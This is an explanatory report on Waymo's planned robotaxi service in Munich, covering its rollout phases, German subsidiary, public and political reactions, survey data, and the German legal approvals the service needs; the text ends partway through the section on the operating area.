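# Waymo's planned robotaxi service in Munich

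## What Waymo announced for Munich and what has happened since

Waymo, an American company that develops and runs driverless cars, began as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 25 August 2026 it announced that it aims to open a robotaxi service to the public in Munich towards the end of 2027. This would be its first service in the European Union. By early October 2026 its cars were on the city's streets with people at the wheel, but it was not yet selling rides there.

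A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on request with no human driver on board. Newspapers also use the word for services that still have an employee in the driver's seat, which causes a lot of confusion about which companies already offer driverless rides.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, and robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, such as a particular part of a city, and brings itself to a safe stop without human help. Most driver-assistance systems in ordinary new cars rank lower because they steer and brake but need a person to keep watching the road. Because of the limits on Level 4 driving, Waymo has to prepare its system for each new city and cannot just move its cars from Phoenix to Munich and start service.

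That system is the Waymo Driver, the company's name for the sensors, computers and software it fits to a car. The sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. According to Waymo's page about Munich, the sensors cover every direction around the car and reach up to 300 metres. The software predicts what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do next, and steers accordingly.

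The Waymo Driver also uses a high-definition map, a detailed three-dimensional record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that Waymo makes by driving its own cars through the streets. While driving, the system compares the map with its sensor data, so it can locate a lane even where a lorry hides the markings.

During tests, a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel and can take over. Waymo also calls this person a "validation driver" or "autonomous specialist". At first the driver steers the car the whole time, and later the system steers while the driver watches.

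### The plan and its phases

Waymo published its plan in a blog post, *Servus München* (2026). It said manually driven cars would appear in Munich "in the coming weeks", starting with high-definition mapping of the local streets and testing with specialists at the wheel. After this validation period, Waymo would "aim to open" rides to the public "towards the end of 2027".

Waymo's Munich page separates two kinds of driving that the blog post combines. People first drive the cars manually, for mapping and validation. The cars then begin to drive themselves, with local safety drivers behind the wheel. After that, Waymo intends to move to "fully autonomous operations", meaning cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

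Some headlines skipped the first phase, in which people drive the cars manually. Holzer reported that mapping trips would start in the coming weeks, but the headline, *Waymo Begins Robotaxi Test Rides in Munich*, implied that robotaxi test rides were already beginning. The headline of a Reuters report by Mehraj (2026), *Waymo to begin testing autonomous vehicles in Munich*, is accurate only in a loose sense. Waymo was about to put cars that can drive themselves on the road, but a person would be steering. The City of Munich was more careful in *The robotaxi provider Waymo is coming to Munich*, which told residents that trained specialists still drive the vehicles manually during the test drives. Nothing in the announcement supports the claim that autonomous testing started in August.

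Waymo described late 2027 as an aim, and it still needed approval from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and from state and local authorities. The company gave no date for the switch from manual to autonomous driving, or for the first trips without a safety driver. Those two dates would be the best early signs of whether the plan is on schedule.

Waymo did not give a fleet size, fares or a service area. *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich*, a Euronews article by Kirstaedter, cites a Business Insider report that Waymo will begin with a small fleet of upgraded electric Jaguar I-Pace cars. Waymo promised to invest in local fleet operations and create skilled jobs, but did not say how many. It also said that in the places where it already operates, its cars have sixteen times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

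About the test drives themselves Waymo is more specific. Its Munich page names seventeen of the city's twenty-five districts:

- in and around the centre, Altstadt-Lehel, Ludwigsvorstadt-Isarvorstadt, Maxvorstadt, Schwabing-West, Au-Haidhausen and Schwanthalerhöhe;
- to the north and east, Moosach, Schwabing-Freimann, Bogenhausen, Berg am Laim and Ramersdorf-Perlach;
- to the west and south, Neuhausen-Nymphenburg, Laim, Hadern, Sendling-Westpark, Untergiesing-Harlaching and the long-named Thalkirchen-Obersendling-Forstenried-Fürstenried-Solln.

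Waymo says the districts "include but are not limited to" those listed. Residents may encounter test cars in these districts, but Waymo has not said that passengers will be able to ride in all of them. Testing typically runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week, so that it covers the city's streets in every condition.

The Waymo Driver has to learn German road signs, which follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals and differ from the signs Waymo's cars read in the United States. Waymo also lists local traffic laws, lane discipline, unfamiliar road layouts and the right-of-way rules for pedestrians and cyclists as things to learn. It plans to gather data on all of this in Munich and adapt the system to it.

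### From the commercial register to the first cars

Waymo was interested in Germany before it announced the Munich service. It has been on the German parliament's lobby register since May 2022, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). An entry shows little more than that a company wants to talk to lawmakers and ministries.

Waymo took its first firm step in the spring of 2026, when it founded a German subsidiary, Waymo Germany GmbH. The newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung broke the story in late June. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo registers German entity in Munich, plans to bring robotaxis to Germany*, relayed that the subsidiary has its business address at Google's Munich office and that its stated purpose is to offer rides in autonomous vehicles and to support other companies that offer them. Waymo would not give a timeline for Germany at that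 point, but it announced one two months later. Holt (2026), in *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*, reported on the day of the announcement that the company had also set up subsidiaries in several European countries that summer.

The industry newsletter Road to Autonomy traced the paperwork behind Waymo's German subsidiary in *Waymo's German Expansion Started Months Before Anyone Noticed* (2026), starting with a power of attorney that Waymo's chief financial officer signed in California in April. Either of the subsidiary's two directors can sign contracts alone, free of the usual German restriction on self-dealing. The newsletter took this as a sign that Waymo wants to move fast, but that may be reading too much into it, because German subsidiaries of foreign groups often have such a clause. The newsletter also reported that Transdev, a transport operator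 that already runs Waymo fleets in several American cities, was advertising for a manager of autonomous driving operations in Munich. It suggested, as a guess, that Transdev might look after Waymo's German fleet.

Waymo's cars appeared in Munich about a month after the announcement. Herger (2026), in *First Waymo Spotted in Munich*, published a photograph of a Waymo car with a safety driver in one of the city's road tunnels. A week later Herger (2026), in *Weiteres Waymo in München*, reported a second sighting, on Prinzregentenstraße, and wrote that Waymos were now appearing everywhere in Munich. Herger's blog is openly enthusiastic about driverless cars, and both posts rely on pictures that other people had put on LinkedIn. The pictures are good evidence that the cars had arrived, but two photographs are not enough to show that they were everywhere. The person at the wheel could have been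 mapping manually or supervising autonomous driving, so neither sighting shows which phase Waymo had reached.

Berlin may become Waymo's second German city. In September, the business magazine manager magazin and the news magazine Der Spiegel reported on internal documents from Berlin's city administration. According to the summary in *Waymo prépare des tests de robotaxi à Berlin* (Tessier, 2026), Waymo could be testing up to 50 vehicles in Berlin before the end of 2026, with a commercial service to follow in 2027. Berlin officials called the talks "very advanced". *Waymo Prepares For Berlin* (Herger, 2026) gives the same number of cars but says their first task is only to make the maps.

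Waymo has not confirmed any of this. It told German journalists only that it wants to extend its service to other cities in the country. ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) reports that the company is working on a start in Munich and "wohl auch" (probably also) in Berlin. The Berlin plan is therefore a well-sourced report about talks, not a second announcement.

| Date | Event | Source |
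|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2022 | Waymo joins the Bundestag's lobby register | Deutscher Bundestag |
| 28 April 2026 | Waymo's finance chief authorises agents in Frankfurt to found a German company | Road to Autonomy |
| 15 June 2026 | Waymo Germany GmbH enters Munich's commercial register | Alvarez |
| 25 August 2026 | Waymo announces the Munich service | Waymo |
| 14 September 2026 | manager magazin's report on Berlin is in circulation | Herger |
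| 15 September 2026 | Waymo announces a partnership with the insurer Allianz Partners | Tessier |
| 25 September 2026 | First report of a Waymo car in Munich traffic | Herger |
| 2 October 2026 | Report of a further car, on Prinzregentenstraße | Herger |

### How large Waymo is, and where it carries passengers

Waymo is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. By August 2026 it had completed more than 20 million trips, and its cars had covered over 350 million kilometres without a human driving. It now gives more than 500,000 rides a week. At that rate, 20 million trips would take forty weeks, so much of Waymo's experience with passengers must be fairly recent. The company also has plenty of money to expand. Mehraj noted that it raised $16 billion earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion.

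Sources differ on the number of cities. In June Alvarez counted eleven, all in the United States, and the City of Munich gave the same figure after the announcement. Waymo gives "15+" on its Munich page. The difference may partly depend on which cities are counted. Waymo names San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix as examples of cities where the service is open to everyone, which suggests that access is still restricted in some of the others. Waymo may also have added cities since the summer. Eleven is the safer figure for the time of the announcement.

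In June, a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Alvarez spoke of "plans already underway" to bring the service to London and Tokyo. Kirstaedter wrote that Waymo had so far operated driverless taxis only in the United States, London and Tokyo, which implies that people in London and Tokyo could already order one. But the same article describes the London cars as test vehicles, and mentions residents who complained in June about the noise as the cars drove back and forth to map their streets.

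The best evidence for London comes from early September, when Uber and the British company Wayve began offering rides to the public. Wayve (2026) called this the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK. Wayve has an interest in being first, but the Associated Press, in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), also described it as London's first self-driving taxi service. If that is right, Waymo had no public service in London at the time. Wayve's rides are not strictly robotaxi rides, as the title of CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) shows. Waymo was still preparing its own London service in early September, and these reports don't rule out a later opening.

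In Tokyo, Waymo works with the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. They have run trials on public roads in seven of the city's wards since April 2025. In September 2026 the test cars still had Nihon Kotsu drivers on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. The partners hope to start a commercial driverless service during 2027 and eventually to run about 100 cars. On 30 October Toyota said that it would also work with Waymo and launch Japan's first driverless taxis in 2027, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Toyota, Waymo to start driverless taxi operations in Japan* (2026). This implies that Tokyo had no driverless taxis at the end of October 2026.

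Uber and its partners Verne and Pony.ai opened a bookable self-driving ride service in Zagreb a week before Waymo's announcement, so Munich would not be the first city in the European Union to have one, contrary to the Euronews headline.

Waymo's timeline in Tokyo also gives a rough measure of how ambitious the Munich date is. Even if the Tokyo service opens on the first day of 2027, at least twenty months will have passed since trials began there. In Munich, Waymo has about fifteen months between the first reported car and the end of 2027. The comparison is imperfect because traffic keeps to the left in Tokyo but to the right in Munich, as in the United States. Still, Alvarez noted that Waymo usually takes months to years to map a new market and train its system there, and then opens rides to its own employees before the public. If it does the same in Munich, the employee rides must also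 fit into those fifteen months.

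## Who welcomes the service and who has reservations

The German federal government, the Bavarian state government and Germany's digital industry association welcome Waymo's plan. Critics worry that robotaxis will put more cars on crowded streets or take passengers away from buses, trains and taxis. Others want robotaxis in Germany but would prefer European companies to build and run them. Christian Hirte, who spoke for the federal transport ministry, praised Waymo for coming and called for European alternatives in the same statement.

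### Supporters in government and industry

Waymo's own case is mainly about safety. Besides the figure on serious injuries, Waymo claimed in its announcement that its cars have fourteen times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and six times fewer that injure cyclists. These figures also matter to people who never plan to ride in a robotaxi, because they will share the street with them. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said "earning the community's trust is our top priority".

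Waymo also says that its service can complement public transport, cycling and walking, but its announcement doesn't explain how. A robotaxi could take someone to a railway station, or home when few trains run. It could also replace the train for the whole trip. Waymo has published nothing about Munich that would encourage passengers to choose one use over the other.

Hirte, parliamentary state secretary in the transport ministry and one of the minister's deputies, treated Waymo's decision as a success for German law. Germany created its legal framework for driverless vehicles in 2021, and in his view Waymo has now recognised that the country offers legal certainty. He said the plan proves that driverless services can run in Germany as a regular business, and he expects autonomous driving to improve life for people of all ages and in all regions. His claim of proof came early, because Waymo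 still needed its approvals. The company's decision shows confidence in the law, which its application will put to the test.

Florian Herrmann, who heads the Bavarian State Chancellery, called autonomous driving a key technology for the car industry's transformation and said that Bavaria wants to be an international leader in it. He said the state could succeed because of its manufacturers, suppliers, researchers and start-ups. "Now we need to move quickly from testing to real-world deployment," he said, and he promised to cut red tape and remove regulatory barriers, without saying which ones. Hirte had described the legal framework as already in place, so the two politicians seem to differ on how much work remains. Kirstaedter reported that Bavaria's economy minister, Hubert Aiwanger, called the announcement a "milestone".

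The City of Munich also presented the plan favourably on its website, calling Munich an excellent environment for autonomous driving. The page promotes the city as a place to do business, so it is weak evidence of what the mayor or the city council thinks.

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the plan on the day it was announced. In *56 Prozent der Deutschen würden in ein selbstfahrendes Taxi steigen* (2026), its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, said that autonomous driving was finally coming to Germany too. He expects Munich and Hamburg to become European pioneers of commercial driverless services, and he sees the plan as a step from trials to regular operation. Bitkom itself lobbies for a faster introduction of automated driving, and its entry for this in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Beschleunigung des Rollouts automatisierten Fahrens in Deutschland* (2026),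 dates from June 2024.

Fred Roeder made a broader case for robotaxis in *Waymo in Munich* (2026), a commentary for the technology site EU Tech Loop that Euronews republished on 28 August. About 20,000 people die on Europe's roads every year, and he attributed 67% of all accidents to drivers' mistakes. He also wrote that robotaxis in large American cities are 12 to 20 times safer than taxis with human drivers. If both claims are right, robotaxis could save many lives by taking over much of the driving, but a small fleet in one city would hardly change the European total. Roeder compares robotaxis with taxi drivers, whereas Waymo uses human drivers in general.

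Roeder expects competition from robotaxis to make rides more affordable. A taxi from Munich's airport to the city centre costs €80 to €90. He thinks people who have late flights or live in remote areas without public transport could benefit most. But Waymo's plan does not yet include fares, and the airport lies outside the city limits, beyond the districts named for test drives.

### The case for blind passengers

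Waymo's announcement also included a statement from Maik Schubert, who runs the Schubert & Wetzel Guide Dog School. Schubert said blind and visually impaired people need reliable mobility, and driverless cars could reduce some of the barriers guide dog users face in ordinary taxis and ride-hailing cars. He looks forward to the independence the cars would bring.

The obvious barrier is a driver who refuses to take a guide dog, though Schubert didn't list the barriers. A driverless car removes that problem if the operator allows guide dogs. It also lets a blind person travel alone without depending on a stranger's goodwill. For someone who can't drive, this is a bigger change than a slightly cheaper or safer taxi ride would be for most other passengers.

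A good taxi driver can call out to a blind passenger, lead them to the car and walk them to the right door at the other end. Waymo would need to replace this help with its app, sounds from the car or staff on the phone. Its announcement for Munich doesn't describe such features or mention wheelchair users, who may need a ramp and someone to secure the chair. The accessibility argument is therefore strongest for people who can find and enter the car by themselves.

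### Worries about streets, public transport and taxis

The day after the announcement, the North Rhine-Westphalian branch of the VCD, a German association that campaigns for environmentally friendly transport, commented on Mastodon. It wrote that Germany already has enough cars and that autonomous taxis are now coming on top of them (VCD Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2026). Besides whether the technology works, the branch wants to know whether robotaxis will replace cars or add more vehicles to roads that are already overloaded.

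The service could either reduce the number of cars in Munich or add to traffic. If a household sells its car because it can call a robotaxi instead, the city has one less car and probably one more free parking space. If passengers would otherwise have cycled or taken the underground, every ride adds a car to the road. Robotaxis also drive empty between rides. The VCD branch raised its concern as a question and did not oppose the Munich service outright.

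*Waymo kommt nach Deutschland*, an article in the science magazine Spektrum, raises the question of whether robotaxis compete with public transport and driverless on-demand buses or usefully add to them. On-demand buses could use much the same technology as Waymo's cars, but they pick up several passengers going in roughly the same direction, so they need fewer vehicles to carry the same number of people. Someone could therefore be enthusiastic about driverless vehicles and still object to a service like Waymo's.

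Taxi businesses have reason to worry, since a robotaxi does the same job without a driver's wages. Part of the trade is already campaigning for better legal protection, although its demands concern competition from hire cars with drivers, not robotaxis. According to taxi heute's *PBefG-Novelle*, the VSPV, an association of taxi and hire-car businesses in North Rhine-Westphalia, wants lawmakers to reform the German Passenger Transport Act (PBefG) to strengthen taxis as part of public transport. The Act sets the licensing rules for taxis, hire cars with drivers and on-demand services. The VSPV argues that customers can hardly tell taxis from hire cars any more, and that lawmakers should act before a court settles the matter.

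The VSPV's campaign is not about Munich or robotaxis, so the association should not be counted as an opponent of Waymo. But its argument that taxis deserve special treatment because they serve the public could be relevant to robotaxis. The taxi trade can ask whether a robotaxi company should get the same treatment and take on the same duties.

The trade magazine Taxi Times was more relaxed about driverless cars in an older issue of its Munich edition, apparently from around 2022. It said it was far too early to write off the taxi, even if the United States appeared to be much further ahead. That view was reasonable at the time, but it is less reassuring now that Waymo has a large business in the United States and a target date for Munich.

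People who live along the test routes could also object to the noise of the mapping cars, as Londoners did.

### Robotaxis from Europe

Hirte welcomed Waymo, but also wants Germany to lead the world in developing and manufacturing driverless vehicles. He said that Europeans should "not only use these technologies but also develop and operate them here". Waymo's arrival shows that the German market is attractive, but it only partly serves Hirte's aim because the company developed its system in the United States.

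A position paper from April 2026 in the Bundestag's lobby register takes this argument much further. *Finanzierung autonomer Mobilität* ("Financing autonomous mobility") has no named author, but it draws on research by Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway company, and by Moia, the Volkswagen subsidiary that is testing driverless vans in Hamburg. It cites forecasts that Europe will have about 17,000 robotaxis by 2030 and about 120,000 by 2035. According to the paper, the United States and China protect their home markets and invest heavily while their companies push into Europe, and without political action, Europe could end up merely buying technology from elsewhere.

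The paper's case is partly economic. It puts the market for AI and digital products in German public transport at €74 billion, with almost 120,000 additional jobs. Those figures cover far more than robotaxis, so they are little help in estimating what Germany would lose if Waymo dominated the robotaxi market.

The paper also raises security concerns. Driverless cars constantly record their surroundings, and their operators store the data and turn it into high-definition maps. The paper warns that hostile actors could control the cars remotely or tamper with them to paralyse a city's transport. It proposes keeping production and control over the data inside the EU. This would give European authorities more power over the companies involved, but it would not by itself make the cars secure, because a badly protected European system would be open to the same attack.

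The paper also presents driverless vehicles as a way to improve public transport. German bus companies are short of about 20,000 drivers, and many more will soon retire. On this view, driverless buses would fill jobs that companies can't find people for. This argument addresses fears about bus drivers losing their jobs, but not fears about taxi drivers losing customers to robotaxis.

The paper calls for €1.5 billion in federal start-up funding between 2027 and 2029. The money would go to three model regions with more than 2,000 vehicles each, where local transport companies would run driverless services with European technology. Of the total, 35% would help the companies buy and integrate the vehicles, with grants covering 80% of the price difference between a driverless vehicle and a conventional one. The remaining 65% would subsidise each kilometre driven, at a rate that falls over time.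 With at least 6,000 vehicles, the funding comes to no more than €250,000 per vehicle. This is a lot of public money for a few years of operation, but only about a tenth of what Waymo raised from investors earlier in 2026.

The model regions would therefore differ from Waymo's service in who is in charge as well as in the supplier's nationality. Public transport companies would run the service and could send the vehicles where buses and trains are scarce. Volkswagen has described its own approach in similar terms. *Why Volkswagen is convinced Waymo and Tesla are vulnerable* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that Sascha Meyer, a managing director of Moia, wants to help existing transport providers rather than run them out of business. This is also a good way for Volkswagen to win these providers as customers.

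German carmakers so far have only a small part in the robotaxi business, as the VCD branch pointed out, counting just ten driverless vans in Moia's Hamburg test. Munich-based BMW says it is concentrating on private cars, but the car industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, quoted in Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026), suspects less flattering reasons.

Roeder sees no conflict between Waymo and the German car industry. He describes firms like Waymo as "companies that program and build your driver", so another company could build the car. He imagines visitors to Munich one day riding in a driverless BMW or Audi made in Germany. That might satisfy a carmaker, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants the software and data to stay in Europe, because Waymo would still control both.

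### What Germans say in surveys

In welcoming Waymo, Rohleder cited a survey in which 56% of Germans said they would use an autonomous taxi. Bitkom's research arm surveyed 1,004 people aged 16 and over across Germany by telephone in July and August 2025, a year before Waymo's announcement. The sampling error is around three percentage points either way, so there is probably a majority in favour, but not a large one.

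Bitkom's *Die Hälfte der Deutschen sagt dem autonomen Fahren eine große Zukunft voraus* (2025) shows that the same people were more willing to use most other driverless vehicles. Willingness to use a driverless taxi has also fallen sharply. It was 74% in Bitkom's *Autonome Mobilität* (2023) and 65% in a survey of 1,005 people that Bitkom published in 2024.

| Would use a driverless … | 2023 | 2025 |
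|---|---|---|
| underground or suburban train | 74% | 72% |
| bus | 73% | 70% |
| minibus or shuttle | 72% | 68% |
| private car | 57% | 57% |
| taxi | 74% | 56% |

A drop of 18 points in two years is too large to be chance. The other figures barely moved, so it doesn't look like a general loss of trust in the technology. Something may have put people off robotaxis in particular, or Bitkom may have changed how it asked about them. Rohleder's claim that public interest is great leaves out this drop.

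In the 2025 survey, 53% of German respondents expected autonomous driving to become the standard, while 43% called it overrated hype that would soon pass.

Bitkom asked the same 1,004 people what they saw as the greatest advantages of self-driving vehicles and what they thought spoke against them (*Schneller ans Ziel, weniger Fahrspaß*, 2025). Half expected less traffic noise, and 47% expected smoother traffic. While 43% hoped for more protection for other road users, only 29% hoped for more protection for the people inside the car.

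Of the respondents, 73% found the legal basis still too uncertain, 63% feared technical problems, 55% feared hackers, and 49% trusted the technology less than a human to handle difficult traffic. The most common concern contrasts with Hirte's praise for Germany's legal certainty. Some respondents may not know that a law exists, while others may know about it but still wonder who would pay if a driverless car hit them.

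The Bitkom (2025) survey also bears on the VCD branch's question of whether robotaxis would replace private cars. Of the 736 respondents with a car in the household, 65% said they would give up a private car under some condition. Flexible and cheap taxis would persuade 35%, and better-developed public transport 39%. Respondents could name several conditions or answer that they would not give up the car under any circumstances. The choice was hypothetical, and giving up a car is harder than saying you might. Still, the answers suggest that a cheap robotaxi service could replace some private cars, though probably far fewer than a third.

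Only 11% of Germans surveyed expected traditional German manufacturers such as Volkswagen, BMW or Mercedes-Benz to win the international race for autonomous driving, against 33% for new Chinese carmakers and 16% for technology companies such as Google. 77% thought that the German industry could not do without partnerships with technology companies. That view is closer to Roeder's position than to a demand for purely European robotaxis, although the survey had no question that directly compared the two.

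TU Berlin's *67 Prozent der Berliner\*innen würden autonome Busshuttles nutzen* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 500 people in Berlin, 67% of whom would ride in driverless bus shuttles. That is almost the same as Bitkom's national figure for minibuses. About 30% said they would use public transport more often if such shuttles existed. Neither survey included questions specifically about Waymo or Munich.

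### The questions in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much it matters that a European company runs the cars. Many of them depend on facts:

- Can Waymo get its approvals before the end of 2027? Hirte considers the legal framework complete, while Herrmann still sees barriers to remove.
- Do Waymo's cars really injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same roads?
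- Would a good record in American cities carry over to Munich? Winter is one reason for doubt, since Waymo still keeps safety drivers on board in American cities with harsh winters, as Kirstaedter noted.
- Would passengers give up private cars, or would they mostly switch from trains, bicycles and taxis? The answer depends partly on fares.
- Who pays when a driverless car causes a crash, and who can get at the recordings from its cameras?
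- Would German carmakers gain more from building cars for a company like Waymo or from developing a rival system, and would public money be enough to make that rival competitive?

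## Which approvals the service needs before the end of 2027

Waymo needs three approvals before it can run cars in Munich with nobody at the wheel. The KBA must approve the car, a state authority must approve the streets where it will drive, and a registration office must register each vehicle. Until then, Waymo can test under a separate KBA permit, as long as a responsible person is on site. The law is in place, as Hirte said, but hardly anyone has used it beyond the testing stage.

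Sections 1d to 1l of the German Road Traffic Act (StVG) have allowed driverless vehicles since 2021 and list what such a vehicle must be able to do. An ordinance from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), sets out how to apply and what to prove. The ministry wanted a central system instead of separate exemptions from each federal state, according to its slides in *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), but it left the choice of streets to the states.

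| Approval | Who applies | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test permit | Vehicle keeper | KBA | Self-driving tests with a responsible person on site |
| Operating permit | Manufacturer | KBA | The car and its driving system |
| Operating area | Vehicle keeper | State authority, plus the federal motorway company for motorways | The roads the car may use without a driver |
| Registration | Vehicle keeper | Registration office | Each individual car |

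The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle and is responsible for it. In Munich, this could be Waymo's German subsidiary or a partner company. The operator also needs a licence under the PBefG to carry paying passengers.

The main part of the AFGBV sets no deadline for these decisions, so Waymo cannot count on an answer by a particular date. Waymo said in August that it was talking to local, state and federal officials about the approvals. It did not say that it had applied for or received any.

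### Mapping and the test permit

The StVG's requirements for driverless vehicles hardly matter while people are steering the cars to map the city. Waymo may already need a test permit, though, because Section 16 of the AFGBV requires one for any vehicle that serves to test or develop automated driving functions. A car that collects map data for the Waymo Driver arguably does that even with a person steering, but the section doesn't mention mapping. On its Munich page, Waymo promises to test under the KBA's guidelines and in line with the StVG and the AFGBV, but it doesn't say whether it has a permit.

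Once the cars drive themselves, Waymo needs the testing permit, even with safety drivers on board. State authorities used to approve such tests. The KBA's *Testing approval* explains that the KBA has done so since the AFGBV came into force, on application by the vehicle's owner. The KBA reviews the documents, consults the local authorities about the area and decides.

The applicant starts with a car that already has an ordinary approval and describes how it has changed the car and what else it plans to change. It must show that:

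- the people involved are competent and reliable;
- the technology meets the current state of the art;
- someone can switch the system off at any time and override it on the spot.

The applicant must also supply anonymous data, such as how often the system was active, the weather and how hard the car braked. A permit normally lasts up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions still hold and the tests have gone well. A permit issued now would therefore last beyond 2027.

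Many companies have obtained a test permit. In June 2024 the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport counted 91 systems with one, about ten of which were roughly Level 4. By April 2026 the KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or 4, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. The KBA publishes a list of its test permits, which is a good place to look for Waymo's.

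But the test permit requires a reliable person on site to supervise the car while a company tests autonomous functions, which could upset Waymo's plan. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) complains that this in practice rules out testing without anyone in the car. The association wants lawmakers to allow driverless tests in two steps, because companies can only learn some things about their operations and passengers when nobody is there to help.

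The KBA can waive many other rules for a test, including the StVG's list of technical abilities, but it cannot waive section 16. An act of May 2026 amended the AFGBV three months after Bitkom's proposal but left the on-site rule in place.

Waymo needs the approvals for regular operation before it can remove its safety drivers, even if the only passengers are its own employees.

### The operating permit for the car

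The manufacturer applies to the KBA for the operating permit. Waymo makes the driving system but another company makes the car, so they will have to settle who applies as the manufacturer. The application includes an operating manual, a safety concept, a plan for protecting the car against hackers, a description of what the system does and a catalogue of test scenarios. The manufacturer must also show that the car copes with conditions that testers can't produce on demand.

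Katrin Leicht, who works on approving autonomous vehicles at the testing company TÜV NORD, described the process in the company's *Autonomous driving* (2026). Experts first review the manufacturer's safety case on paper. They then test dangerous situations, such as emergency braking, on a closed site and watch how the car behaves in real traffic. Simulations can replace tests in snow or heavy rain, but only if the manufacturer proves the results are reliable. The rules provide only a framework, so the experts have to work out the tests for each vehicle. This makes it hard to predict how long the tests will take.

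The AFGBV's technical requirements include recognising police officers' hand signals, emergency vehicles, roadworks and missing lane markings. When the car crosses the path of someone with right of way, it must normally keep more than three seconds from a possible collision. It must also predict what other road users will do, assuming that a moving vehicle can brake at no more than ten metres per second squared, which is a very hard stop.

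The rules are less clear about how safe the car has to be overall. Under section 4, the KBA grants the permit if the car neither impairs the safety and flow of traffic nor endangers anyone's life or health. No car, with or without a driver, could meet that requirement if it were taken literally. Bitkom wants to replace this wording with the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual standard in international safety rules. An annex to the AFGBV is more practical, requiring test cases suitable for showing that the car is safer than cars driven by people. Leicht described a slightly lower standard, "at least as safe". Waymo's American crash record is relevant to this comparison, but the KBA chooses its test scenarios to suit the area where the car will operate.

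The KBA and the Federal Office for Information Security also check the protection against hackers, using a car that the manufacturer provides free of charge. After approval, the KBA can demand access to the software and algorithms. It must withdraw the permit if the car no longer meets the requirements, and can suspend the permit while investigating a suspicion. Bitkom wants the KBA to warn the manufacturer first because a suspension could do lasting damage to a business.

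Software updates could cause Waymo more trouble in everyday operation, because the KBA must approve any change to an approved car before the manufacturer uses it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that the VDV, the association of German public transport companies, thinks an update that only makes the ride more comfortable should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system. A company that wants to improve its software every few weeks would need a quick way to get minor changes approved.

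### The safe stop

The StVG calls the safe stop of a Level 4 car the minimal-risk condition: the car stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste list the situations in which the car must do this:

- it could only continue by breaking a traffic rule;
- it reaches the limits of what the system can handle, or the edge of its operating area;
- a technical fault affects its ability to drive;
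- a passenger or the person supervising it switches the system off;
- the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it;
- the supervisor tells it to do something that would endanger people.

A stopped car can itself be a danger. Leicht gives the example of a car that stops on tram tracks, which could happen in Munich. If the stop endangers traffic, the operator must remove the car from the road immediately. Bitkom wants the authorities to interpret this requirement practically, in line with the rules for ordinary cars.

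The radio link is also in dispute. An operator must show that someone can switch off the system or release a manoeuvre "at any time". Bitkom points out that even good mobile connections drop briefly, for example when a car switches networks. It wants the rules to make clear that short gaps are acceptable if the operator has a backup. Otherwise, an authority could suspend or withdraw the approval over an ordinary network failure.

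### Technical supervision and remote driving

German law requires a person, called the "technical supervision", to take responsibility for a driverless car remotely. This person can switch off the autonomous driving system and approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it is stuck.

In Leicht's example, a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. The car is programmed to follow the traffic rules strictly, so it requests permission from the control centre. The supervisor looks at the situation and agrees. The car's software then checks whether the manoeuvre would endanger anyone and, if not, does the steering and braking itself.

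The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport says the supervisor is not a substitute driver and doesn't have to watch the car constantly. The car must alert the supervisor when it needs attention. Germany created the role partly to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, particularly its rules on how a person can deactivate the vehicle.

In remote driving, a person somewhere else steers the car using cameras and a control desk. Germany's 2021 law doesn't cover this, but a 2025 ordinance allows it in time-limited trials. Waymo doesn't need remote driving. Its remote assistance staff in the United States do a job closer to technical supervision. They respond when the software can't determine what to do and requests help, but the software keeps control of the car.

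Germany's formal requirements for supervisors and their assistants could be new to Waymo. Under the AFGBV, a supervisor must have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible. Supervisors can use assistants without such a degree, but the assistants need three years' experience in the transport or motor trade and must complete training that ends with a practical test at least once a year.

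The supervisor must also be a named individual. Bitkom would prefer to let a company take on the role and divide the tasks among its staff, which would make large fleets easier to run. The sections on the keeper's and the supervisor's duties don't limit how many cars one supervisor can oversee, so Waymo wouldn't necessarily need a supervising engineer for every few cars.

The service will still need people in Munich. If a defect causes the safe stop, a person has to drive the car until it is repaired. Above walking pace, the AFGBV requires this person to sit in the car. At walking pace, they may use a remote control from up to six metres away. A control room in another city or country could therefore handle the solid line, but it could not drive a defective car.

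### The operating area and the city's say

Once the car has its operating permit, the keeper applies to the state authority for approval of the operating area. The AFGBV requires the keeper to submit the permit with this application, so Waymo can't get the area approved first, but it can prepare the paperwork and talk to officials early.

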